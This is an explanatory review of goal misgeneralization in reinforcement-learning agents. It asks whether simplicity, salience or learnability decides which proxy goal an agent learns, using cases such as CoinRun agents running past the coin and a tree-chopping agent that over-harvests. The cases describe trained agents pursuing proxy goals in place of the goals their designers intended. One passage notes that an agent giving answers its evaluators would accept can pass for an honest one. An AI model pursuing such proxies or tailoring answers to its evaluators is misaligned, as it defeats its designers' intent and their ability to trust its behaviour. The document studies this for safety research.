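# Experimental designs that separate simplicity from salience and learnability in learned goals

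## What are simplicity, salience and learnability, and why ask which of them selects the goal?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The term comes from work on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer sets the reward to match an intended goal, but another goal may earn the same reward in every training situation, and the agent can learn this proxy goal instead. Why an agent learns one goal rather than another that fits equally well is an open question. Researchers have suggested that the agent ends up with the goal that has the shortest description, the goal whose cue stands out most in its input, or the goal that it learns fastest. In the documented cases, one goal tends to have all three advantages, so it is hard to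 tell which advantage mattered.

### One agent, two goals

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent is trained in small rooms laid out as grids. Each room has four tiles, each with a colour and some black dots. In every training room, exactly one tile is red, and it is also the only one with an odd number of dots. The agent receives an image of the room, moves one square at a time, and earns a reward of 1 when it steps on that tile. After enough training, it walks straight to it.

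"Go to red" and "go to odd" both describe what the agent does in training. The training set is ambiguous because the red tile in every room is also the one with an odd number of dots, so both goals lead to the same path and the same reward. More rooms of this kind would not show which goal the agent has learned. That requires a conflict test, where the two goals pick out different tiles. For example, a room could contain a red tile with four dots, a blue tile with three, and two other tiles that are neither red nor odd. An agent that goes to the red tile in room after room has learned "go to red". If the agent gets stuck against a wall, the test does not show which goal it has learned.

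In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) set up image classification the same way. In their "diagonal" training set, colour and shape always change together, so either cue gives the right label. The test images lie off the diagonal, where the cues disagree. They also prove that a classifier that follows one cue perfectly over all combinations must score at chance on every other cue.

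*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest formal version for agents. In the paper, a level is a single layout, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. The training rooms above are all non-distinguishing levels, and the conflict test is a distinguishing level.

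Training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy even when some levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose one training room in a thousand is a conflict room in which only the odd tile gives reward. An agent that always goes to red then loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so a training process that stops within that margin of the optimum may not correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training process's tolerance for error, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but gives no reason to expect it over the intended one.

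In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honesty. They show that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can look just as good in training.

Suppose the designer wanted the agent to go to the odd tile, but it walks to red in the conflict room. This is goal misgeneralization as defined in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), because the agent gets little reward yet acts capably and appears to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it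 to do that task. An agent that never learned to tell odd from even is a borderline case under this stricter definition. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally, and "pursues" here describes only behaviour.

Two settings of a network's weights can perform equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Shah and colleagues say that which one training reaches depends on the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings among rules that fit equally well) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. A random number called the seed fixes those weights and the order of the data. Each seed gives one independent agent, so asking which goal is learned means asking how often each goal is learned across many seeds. Simplicity, salience and learnability are competing accounts of the inductive biases.

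### The properties on the same tiles

Predictivity is how often a cue gives the right answer on the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a two-class problem as the probability that the cue's sign matches the label. Redness and oddness both have a predictivity of 1 in the training rooms, so predictivity cannot explain the choice between them.

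"Simplicity" here means description length, the number of bits or symbols needed to state a rule in a given language, unless another measure is named. In a language with words for colour, counting and remainders, "colour = red" takes three symbols and "count mod 2 = 1" takes five, so red is simpler. In a language that has a single word for "odd" and describes colour by three brightness values, odd takes one symbol and red needs a condition on each of the three values, so odd is simpler.

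The standard way around this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a universal computer. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) explains that switching from one universal computer to another changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed constant. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but for rules as short as "go to red" it can be larger than the difference researchers hoped to measure. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so researchers use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file.

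Salience is how strongly a cue is present in the input, regardless of the rule that uses it. Red is more salient than the dots because it fills a whole tile, while the dots cover a few pixels. A designer could shrink the red to a thin border and print the dots large without changing the wording of either rule.

Learnability is how fast a given learner learns a rule when that rule alone predicts the reward. One could measure it for red by training fresh agents in rooms where the red tile gives the reward and the dot counts are random, and recording how much training they need. For odd, one would randomise the colours instead. The result depends on both the rule and the learner. A network with a built-in counting module might learn odd easily, while another network might barely learn it.

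Researchers do not keep these terms separate. Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean how easily a model can extract a feature, and they vary it in two ways. Amplification enlarges or repeats a feature, which is close to changing its salience. Nesting puts the feature under layers of nonlinear transformation, which is closer to making the rule itself harder. They also point out that an earlier notion of feature "strength" mixes availability with predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a label's measured availability rises both when the model learns the label faster and when the label correlates better with the truth. Langosco and colleagues, listing reasons to expect proxies, say that proxies tend to be easier to learn because they may use simpler features, which treats simplicity as a cause of learnability. That may be right, but it needs testing.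 The tiles as first described cannot test it because red is probably the simplest, most salient and easiest feature to learn. The same may be true of "move right" in CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues showed agents running past the coin they were trained to collect.

### Why simple functions might fill weight space

The case for simplicity is a counting argument. Each setting of a neural network's weights makes the network compute some function from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function, but some functions have far more settings than others, so randomly drawn weights produce some functions very often and others almost never.

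*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* uses the idea of monkeys at typewriters to explain why random processes can favor simple outputs. A monkey at a typewriter with M keys produces any given text of 1,000 characters with probability 1/M^1000. If the monkey instead types into a computer that runs the text as a program, it has a 1/M^21 probability of typing a 21-character program that prints "01" five hundred times, which also produces 1,000 characters. Patterned outputs are more likely because they have short programs, which random typing produces far more often than long ones. In the analogy to neural networks, the weights correspond to the typed program and the network to the computer that runs it.

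Valle Pérez and colleagues take the precise form from Dingle and colleagues:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here f is a function the network can compute, and P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it. K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity K(f). The constants a and b depend on the map and on the chosen approximation but not on f. Dingle and colleagues find that a is usually within a factor of ten of 1, and they take b to be about 0 unless there is evidence otherwise. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function with K̃(f) of 20 bits has a probability of at most about one in a million, and one with 30 bits at most about one in a billion. A simple function's probability can be well below its bound.

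Anyone who has the map can list all its functions with their probabilities. An efficient code then gives each function f a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, short for common functions and long for rare ones. The codeword and the map together completely describe f, so the shortest description of f, given the map, cannot be much longer than −log₂ P(f). Rearranging that inequality gives the bound. The argument requires the map itself to be simple, because otherwise its description would dominate the total length. It also requires a large number of functions, many more weight settings than functions, and a nonlinear map. Replacing K with K̃ further requires that the map does not mostly produce outputs that look random but have short programs, as the digits of π do.

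To extend the argument from random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, samples close to uniformly from the weight settings that make no errors on the training data. Under that assumption, the probability that training produces a particular function f that fits the training set S is P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. Since P(S) is the same for all of these functions, training doesn't change the odds between any two of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues offer some evidence for the assumption and say that it needs much further work.

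Scimeca and colleagues apply the argument about functions to cues. They define the complexity of a cue as that of the simplest function that reproduces its labels almost without error, and they argue that solutions that follow a simple cue occupy more of the weight space. The argument extends to goals because an agent's policy is also a function, from images to actions. The policies that go to red and those that go to odd are separate groups within the set of policies that solve the training rooms. Both groups need the same ability to walk around, so the difference in their description lengths is roughly the difference in length between the test for red and the test for odd. If the argument holds, agents will learn the goal with the shorter description in most seeds.

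This last step is the weakest. The bound is only an upper bound and applies to single functions, whereas the prediction compares whole groups of policies. The sampling argument also assumes a fixed training set, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data as it trains.

### Two rival predictions

If salience selects the goal, agents learn to follow the strongest cue. In Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, each cue enters the input as its value multiplied by an amplification factor. In a single linear unit, a cue with three times the amplitude changes the weights three times as much per training step, and each unit of weight has three times the effect on the output, so the response to that cue at first grows nine times as fast. Hermann and colleagues show, for wide two-layer networks and with some simplifying approximations, that linear networks nevertheless end up with no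 bias towards the amplified cue, while networks of ReLU units (which pass positive signals and block negative ones) do end up with one. In the tile rooms, making the red borders small and the dots large should switch agents from the red rule to the odd rule, although neither rule has become shorter.

If learnability selects the goal, the network keeps the rule it learns first, because learning that rule removes the pressure to learn the other. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) describes this mechanism for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss that shrinks as the network grows confident in the right answer. The training signal from one example has size 1/(1 + e^m), where m measures how confidently correct the network already is. The signal is 0.5 at m = 0 and below 0.007 at m = 5. Once a fast-learned cue has raised m on every example, hardly any signal is left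 for learning a slower one. The paper proves a version of this for two features in an idealised linear regime, where strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features hinder the learning of rare ones.

Rewards ought to work similarly, though this is an analogy and not part of the proof. An agent that reaches the red tile every time already collects the full reward, so it would gain nothing by looking at the dots.

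The accounts overlap. A larger cue is usually faster to learn, so salience might matter only because it affects learning speed, and the same could be true of description length. The accounts become separate hypotheses only where salience or description length still affects which goal is learned after learning speed has been matched.

### What a designer would do differently

The most direct remedy for an ambiguous training set is to add conflict rooms and reward the right choice in them. This should work whichever account is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that automatically searches for such levels. They assume that the designer can train on these levels and that the reward in them is reliable. If either assumption fails, some ambiguity remains in the training set, and the learner's biases determine which goal it learns.

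If description length governs those leanings, the designer should pick a goal that takes fewer symbols to state, or make the proxy's description longer, for instance by varying the coinciding colour from room to room on a complicated schedule. Making the dots bigger would not help. If salience governs them, the designer should make the dots bigger and mute the colours, and can leave the goal as complicated as it is.

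If the first rule learned shuts out the rest, the designer should change the order of training. A few rooms with random colours, where only oddness is rewarded, should affect the learned goal far more at the start of training than at the end, after the agent has settled on red. If the sampling argument behind the simplicity account is right, the timing of these rooms would make no difference, because the result depends only on which functions fit the whole training set.

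## Why can the known cases of goal misgeneralization not tell the three apart?

The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization come from two papers. Langosco and colleagues built four in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates a new layout for every level, and Shah and colleagues built two in small gridworlds. In five of the six, the trained agent's behaviour looks simpler than the alternative. In the sixth, Tree Gridworld, the agent behaved more simply only for part of its training. This pattern fits the simplicity account but does not separate it from salience or learnability, because neither team measured how long the competing rules were or how strongly each cue appeared in the input, or compared how fast an agent learns each rule on its own. In most of the cases, more than one of the three probably favoured the winning rule.

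### CoinRun

A CoinRun level is an obstacle course seen from the side. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for touching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin next to a wall at the right end. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random spot within reach. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

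This conflict test is noisy because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, not because it was looking for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and a different training algorithm, then made the coin invisible, and the average reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they may still have had a weak tendency to go towards it.

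When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the test. A reader, adamShimi, put the drop in failures at about a factor of three in a comment on an earlier forum post about the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021). Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

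Moving some of the coins changes predictivity, because running right no longer earns the reward every time, but it leaves the wording of both rules and the look of the coin the same. The bias towards running right was therefore weak enough for a small loss of reward to overcome it. This is equally true whether the bias came from simplicity, salience or learning speed.

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agents were heading right or heading for the wall, since either would explain the behaviour. They made the end wall permeable, and the agents ran on through it in all 114 cases where they reached it. The agent's network has an actor output, which chooses actions, and a critic output, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it, so the actor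 and the critic had learned different proxies.

The actor and critic share the network's visual layers and receive the same images, so the strength of the visual cues cannot fully explain why their outputs differ. A more likely reason is that they have different things to learn. The actor can press right almost everywhere in a level, whereas the critic has to recognise when the reward is near, and the wall is a good sign of that.

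### The two mazes

In the corner maze, the agent is a mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then put it at a random spot in the test. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on random cheese positions, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

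Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this task on a 15-by-15 grid and mixed in levels where the cheese was away from the corner. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the agents still went to the corner when these levels made up less than about 10% of the total.

The second maze removes position as a cue by putting the reward at a yellow diagonal line that appears at a random place in each training maze. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in the maze, so that one object matched the training line's colour and the other its shape. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the path to the gem passed through the red line). jbkjr and Langosco had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. That agent also chose the object with the matching colour almost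 every time. Later maze experiments examined this preference again.

Which cue is the proxy in this maze depends on what the designer wanted. Going to the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things. The maze is still useful here because both rules fit the training data perfectly and the agent strongly favours one of them.

### Keys, shields and trees

In Keys and Chests, the agent picks up keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

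Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi suggested that the agent might instead want to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Langosco and colleagues report much lower reward on the test mazes but don't count how often each behaviour occurred. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests in training and reversed the numbers in the test. Ordinary training again failed until about 10% of the training levels were like those in the test.

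Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. It loses 1 point when it touches a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

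Shah and colleagues trained some agents in episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ended with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes showed no such difference. On average, the 25-step agents fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. The published curves average eight seeds, so they do not show whether every agent fell in the middle or whether some learned the intended goal and others did not.

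Tree Gridworld is a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. With n trees left, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

This gives about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one tree, and one in a million with none. An agent that chops down every tree therefore waits a very long time for its next reward.

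The agent learns continuously, with no resets and no separate test phase. It first moves at random and rarely chops. As it gets better at chopping, it keeps chopping even when few trees are left, and most copies of the grid lose all their trees. After a long period with almost no reward, it learns to spare the last one to three trees. Eventually it chops mainly when seven or more are standing. Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other seeds.

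### What the researchers measured

The table compares the competing rules in each case. It lists the proxy first, except in the line maze, where the designer's intention is an open question. "By design" means the setup fixes the answer. "Plausible" means there is an argument for the answer but no measurement.

| Case and competing rules | Description length | Salience | Learning speed | Predictivity in training |
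|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: go right, or reach the coin | Plausible: going right has the shorter policy | Unknown: no single cue in the image stands for "right" | Plausible: going right is faster | By design: 1 for both |
| Corner maze: reach the corner, or reach the cheese | Plausible but uncertain: a fixed target may shorten the policy | Unknown | Plausible: the corner is faster | By design: 1 for both |
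| Line maze: go to yellow, or go to the line | Plausible: colour is shorter in terms of pixels, but not in English | Unknown: the same pixels carry both cues | Plausible: colour is faster | By design: 1 for both |
| Keys and Chests: collect keys, or open chests | Plausible: the proxy has the shorter policy, but not the shorter goal | Unknown | Plausible: collecting keys is faster | By design: 1 for the intended goal. Unknown for the proxy, but below 1 |
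| Monster Gridworld: always want shields, or only while monsters remain | Plausible: the proxy leaves out a condition | By design: equal for a single shield and a single apple. Unknown for the absence of monsters | Unknown | By design: 1 for the intended goal. Unknown for the proxy, but below 1 |
| Tree Gridworld: chop fast, or chop sustainably | Plausible: the proxy leaves out a condition | By design: both rules use the same trees. Unknown for the number left | Measured only in part: fast chopping came first, but nobody compared the rules by training each alone | Plausible: near 1 for both at first, then lower for the proxy |

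Predictivity is the only property that the setups control well. Nobody calculated a description length for any of these rules. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents entirely on levels built to separate the two goals, and Shah and colleagues trained some CoinRun agents with widely scattered coins, so that only the intended rule reliably earned the reward. But neither team trained matching agents on the proxy alone, so there is no comparison of how fast the two rules are learned. Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the critic in CoinRun and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. But the map shows how a trained network responds to the image, which doesn't establish how strong the cues were before training.

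Salience is also hard to apply to some of the proxies. An agent can run right without looking for any particular object, so this proxy has no size or contrast to compare with the coin's. In Monster Gridworld, each shield and each apple takes up one cell in its own layer of the input, so neither object stands out more than the other. The agent has to notice that no monsters are left, which the input shows only by leaving the monster layer empty.

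Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closer to changing one property at a time in another maze, where the cheese usually sits on a dish. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" have the same form and are about equally long. To bias the agent towards the dish, they encoded the dish's position in six layers of the input and the cheese's position in only one. This makes the dish more salient without changing either rule. But the extra layers also give the network more weights through which to learn the dish's position, so "go to the dish" is probably faster to learn as well.

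### A simple policy or a simple goal?

jbkjr and Langosco offer a hypothesis about why running right wins in CoinRun. The policy is "simple in terms of its action space", because the agent only has to move as far right as possible. They apply the same explanation to the corner maze.

The hypothesis is about the policy. A goal specifies only which outcomes earn reward, and its complexity can differ greatly from the policy's. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but a policy that achieves it against a good player is very long. In CoinRun, "touch the coin" and "touch the right end" are about equally short as goals, but the first needs a more complex policy. To reach the right end, an agent needs only to press right and jump over obstacles. To reach the coin wherever it is, the agent also has to find the coin in the image, compare the coin's position with its own, and sometimes turn back.

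The explanation works less well in the corner maze. adamShimi objected that going to the top right corner seems much more complex than always moving right. The way these mazes are made supports the objection. Procgen builds them with Kruskal's algorithm, which normally leaves just one route between any two squares, so the mouse must often go left or down to reach the corner. A policy for reaching the corner therefore needs most of the same route-finding as a policy for reaching the cheese, but it doesn't have to read the target's position from the image.

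In the other three games with a clear proxy, goal simplicity and policy simplicity even seem to favor different goals. "Open chests" is a shorter goal than "collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests", but the agent's policy may still be the shorter one because it never has to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. In Monster Gridworld, the intended goal consists only of the points for apples and the penalty for monsters, but achieving it requires a rule for when to stop collecting shields, which the proxy policy doesn't need. In Tree Gridworld, "chop as many trees as possible over the long run" is hardly longer than "chop trees as fast as possible", but only the first requires a policy that counts trees.

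The counting argument for simplicity concerns functions from images to actions, so the relevant measure is policy length. If that is the right measure, a designer gains little by choosing a goal that is short to state if its policy is still long. Published claims are often less specific. For example, Armstrong and colleagues write that the AI "selects the simplest goal compatible with the data" without measuring the length of either the goal's statement or the policy.

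Learning speed explains the CoinRun result just as well. The training algorithm makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. In training levels the coin is always to the right, so moving right helps from almost every position. A small change near the network's output can make it start to favour that action everywhere, before it has learned what a coin looks like. Once the agent reliably reaches the end of the level, recognising the coin brings no extra reward. Langosco and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that the proxy "appears to be easier for the agent to learn".

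The two explanations also agree on what should happen when the coin is moved in some training levels. Running right then sometimes misses the reward, so training favors learning about the coin. adamShimi suggested that simplicity might still make a distinct prediction, that correcting the agent might take fewer examples when the proxy and the intended goal are closer in complexity. He noted that CoinRun seems to go against this, because the gap looks large and moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough.

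The corner maze also gives no support to the claim that complexity sets the size of the bias. Its gap looks smaller, yet the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study needed about 10%. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two experiments used different games and different kinds of input.

Keys and Chests has a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests, which would make collecting them faster to learn. But picking up a key itself earns no reward, so keys can speed up learning only indirectly, for instance if the critic learns to predict more reward once the agent holds a key.

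### What Tree Gridworld shows about order

Tree Gridworld is the only one of the six cases in which the researchers tracked the choice between the two rules during training. At various points, Shah and colleagues placed the agent in grids with a set number of trees and scored how readily it chopped, from 0 for a random policy to 1 for a greedy one. Early in training, the agent showed the simpler behaviour, chopping even with only one to three trees. By the end, the more complex behaviour had replaced it, and the agent's score was near 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven.

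This is evidence about the order in which the agent learned the two behaviours. It does not show that training ultimately favours the simpler one, since the agent finished with the more complex one. The agent switched because its experience changed. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward, so its experience was consistent with both goals. After it had destroyed most of the trees, fast chopping brought almost no reward.

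Even the order in which the agent learned its policies is weak evidence about simplicity. An agent has to be able to chop trees before holding back is useful, so all three accounts would predict that chopping comes first. In another version, Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the agent wiped out the trees for good. Greedy chopping was the last policy it learned only because no reward was left to learn from.

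The same caution applies when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued training in the maze with the dish, where one level in a thousand separated the cheese from the dish. The agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, longer training brought diminishing returns. An agent that goes to the dish at 200 million steps might therefore stop doing so with more training. In CoinRun with every coin at the right end, no level would correct the agent, however long it trains. An early tendency to run right could then last, as the learning-speed account predicts.

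### Does agreement across the cases favour simplicity?

A defender of the simplicity account could accept all of this and still argue that the cases together are evidence for it, even if no single one is decisive. Outside Tree Gridworld, the agent's final policy is arguably the simpler one in all five cases (a platform game, three mazes and a gridworld). If simplicity played no role, the defender would say, at least one of those agents should have learned the more complicated rule.

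This is a good argument against the view that agents choose between goals at random. Suppose each observed result has a probability of 0.9 if the simplicity account is true and 0.5 if agents choose at random. Five independent results would then favour simplicity over random choice by (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19 to 1.

The argument is much weaker against the learning-speed account. If the simpler policy is also the faster one to learn in every case, each result has a probability of about 0.9 under both accounts, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many cases there are. Even if each result had a probability of only 0.8 under the learning-speed account, five cases would favour simplicity by only about 1.8 to 1.

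These figures are also valid only if the cases are independent, and they are not. Four of the five come from Procgen and share a training algorithm, a network design and most of their settings, so a quirk of that setup could appear in all four. People also judged which policy was simpler after seeing which one the agent learned. If the agent in the line maze had gone to the red line, someone could have said that a line is simpler than a colour because its shape stays the same under different lighting.

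The way researchers find such cases also makes it hard to tell the three apart. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization. Someone who wants to demonstrate the failure will look for a proxy that a network picks up readily, and will probably choose one that is simple, easy to see and quick to learn. A proxy with only one of these advantages might not produce a failure, and would then be less likely to appear in a paper.

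## How can each property be measured without measuring the others?

To find out which property determines the goal a network learns, an experimenter has to vary one property while holding the other two constant, which requires a separate measure of each. Several of the usual measures of description length and salience don't qualify because researchers calculate them from how fast a network learns, so they change with learning speed. Researchers can instead measure simplicity by the number of symbols in a rule, salience by the size and contrast of a cue in the image, and learnability by the time a network needs to learn each rule on its own, though these measures are fairly crude.

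### Counting the symbols in a rule

The simplest way to measure a rule's description length is to count the literals in the shortest logical formula that expresses it. A literal is one mention of an input, with or without "not" in front of it.

Take three inputs a, b and c, each true or false. "Majority" is true when at least two of them are true. "Parity" is true when an odd number of them are, which is the "odd number of dots" rule for a tile with room for three dots. With only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest formulas are:

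majority = (a and b) or (c and (a or b))

parity = (a and ((b and c) or (not b and not c))) or (not a and ((b and not c) or (not b and c)))

Majority needs 5 literals and parity needs 10. Adding "xor", the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true, to the language makes parity the shorter rule. Parity becomes "a xor b xor c", with 3 literals, while majority still needs more than 3 because no formula that mentions each input only once can compute it.

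Researchers choose these primitives for their own purposes. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds its formulas from "and", "or" and "xor". It leaves out majority because English has no equally direct word for it, even though majority is more computationally efficient. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) grades concepts for language models using a language in which "more than c objects" belongs to the lowest complexity class and "more than a share p of the objects" to the next. These choices are sensible for rules that people will read, but a neural network may not have the same primitives.

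An experimenter can make the result depend less on the language by choosing several plausible languages before training and measuring the length of each goal's description in all of them. Some comparisons give the same result in every one. For example, "red and in the left half" is longer than "red" unless the language has a single word for the combination.

Literal counts have the advantage of requiring no images or training. The count for "odd" is the same whether the dots are large or tiny, and whether a network learns it in an hour or never. However, the count starts from named inputs such as "dot a is present", so it leaves out the work of finding the dots among the pixels.

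Another measure, which doesn't depend on the choice of words, is how often a small change in the input changes the answer. Flipping one input always changes parity but changes majority only half the time, and adding "xor" to the language affects neither figure. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier work on a related quantity, the frequency of a function, which found that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions first. How often the answer changes still depends on how the experimenter encodes the inputs. If one input already encoded whether the number of dots was odd, parity would depend on that input alone.

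### Using the network as the language

Since the choice of language is arbitrary, one could use the network itself as the language and look for the smallest network that can compute the rule. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) treats networks as representation languages alongside logical formulas, and describes linear threshold functions as the simplest neural language. A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the total reaches a set level. A single unit with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 can compute majority, but no single unit can compute parity.

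Two units can compute the parity of three inputs if the inputs also connect directly to the output unit. The hidden unit computes majority, and the output unit adds the inputs, subtracts 2 if majority is on, and switches on if the result is 1. In a network where each layer connects only to the next, the usual construction has three hidden units and an output unit. The number of units therefore depends on which connections the experimenter permits, much as the literal count depends on the words.

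Scimeca and colleagues used parameter counts to compare visual cues. The network has to find these cues in the image, so the size of the smallest network that succeeds can depend on how the experimenter draws the cue as well as on the rule. Researchers usually look for that network by training networks of different sizes, but when one fails, it may have been too small or the training may not have worked.

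An experimenter can also measure a rule's simplicity by how often random weights produce it. According to the counting argument for simplicity, a function with probability P(f) has a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. An experimenter can estimate P(f) for rules with three inputs by drawing millions of random networks and counting how many produce each rule, but in networks of a realistic size, even a common function is far too rare to measure this way.

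Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how much of the weight space around a trained network gives nearly the same behaviour. They change the weights along a random direction until the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the region's volume, then weight the volume by the distribution of initial weights to estimate the probability of drawing such a network at random.

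Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume for Pythia 31M, a small language model, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per weight. Computers often store a weight in 32 bits, so either the estimated volume is still much too small or the initial distribution is a poor code for trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. The basic method nearly always gives estimates millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few unusually long directions account for most of the volume and random sampling misses them. Scherlis and Belrose get larger, and therefore better, estimates by sampling more heavily in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

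The estimates do track complexity in one test. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training images but do badly on others, and it ended with a smaller volume than a normal classifier, which means a longer description. For much of training, though, it had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, so the comparison depends on when the volumes are measured.

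Two further problems make this a poor measure for comparing goals. The volume covers everything the network does, so the difference between "go to red" and "go to odd" would be a small gap between two very large and uncertain numbers. The volume also changes with salience. For example, suppose a unit adds two cues, each worth +1 or −1, using random weights from the same bell curve, and answers with the sign of the total. It can follow either cue or do the opposite of either cue, which gives four possible rules. If the cues are equally strong, each rule has a probability of 0.25, or a description length of 2 bits. Tripling the amplitude of one cue raises the probability of following it to about 0.40 and lowers the probability of following the other to about 0.10. Their description lengths become 1.3 and 3.3 bits, although the wording of both rules is unchanged.

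### Prequential code length

The most popular measure of description length for neural networks is the prequential code length, the total number of bits a sender uses to transmit a dataset's labels to a receiver as compactly as possible. Both have the same images and identical untrained networks, but only the sender has the labels. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, a good code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.93 takes about 0.1 bits. After each label, both parties train their networks on everything sent so far and use the updated networks for the next label.

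By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network without further messages. The total cost therefore covers both the labels and the network. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, isolate the network's share by subtracting what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i | x_i)], summed over i = 1 to N

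Here x_i and y_i are the i-th image and its label, p_i is the network trained on the labels before y_i, and p_N is the final network. Each term is the network's extra loss from not having finished learning. On a graph of loss against number of labels, the description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

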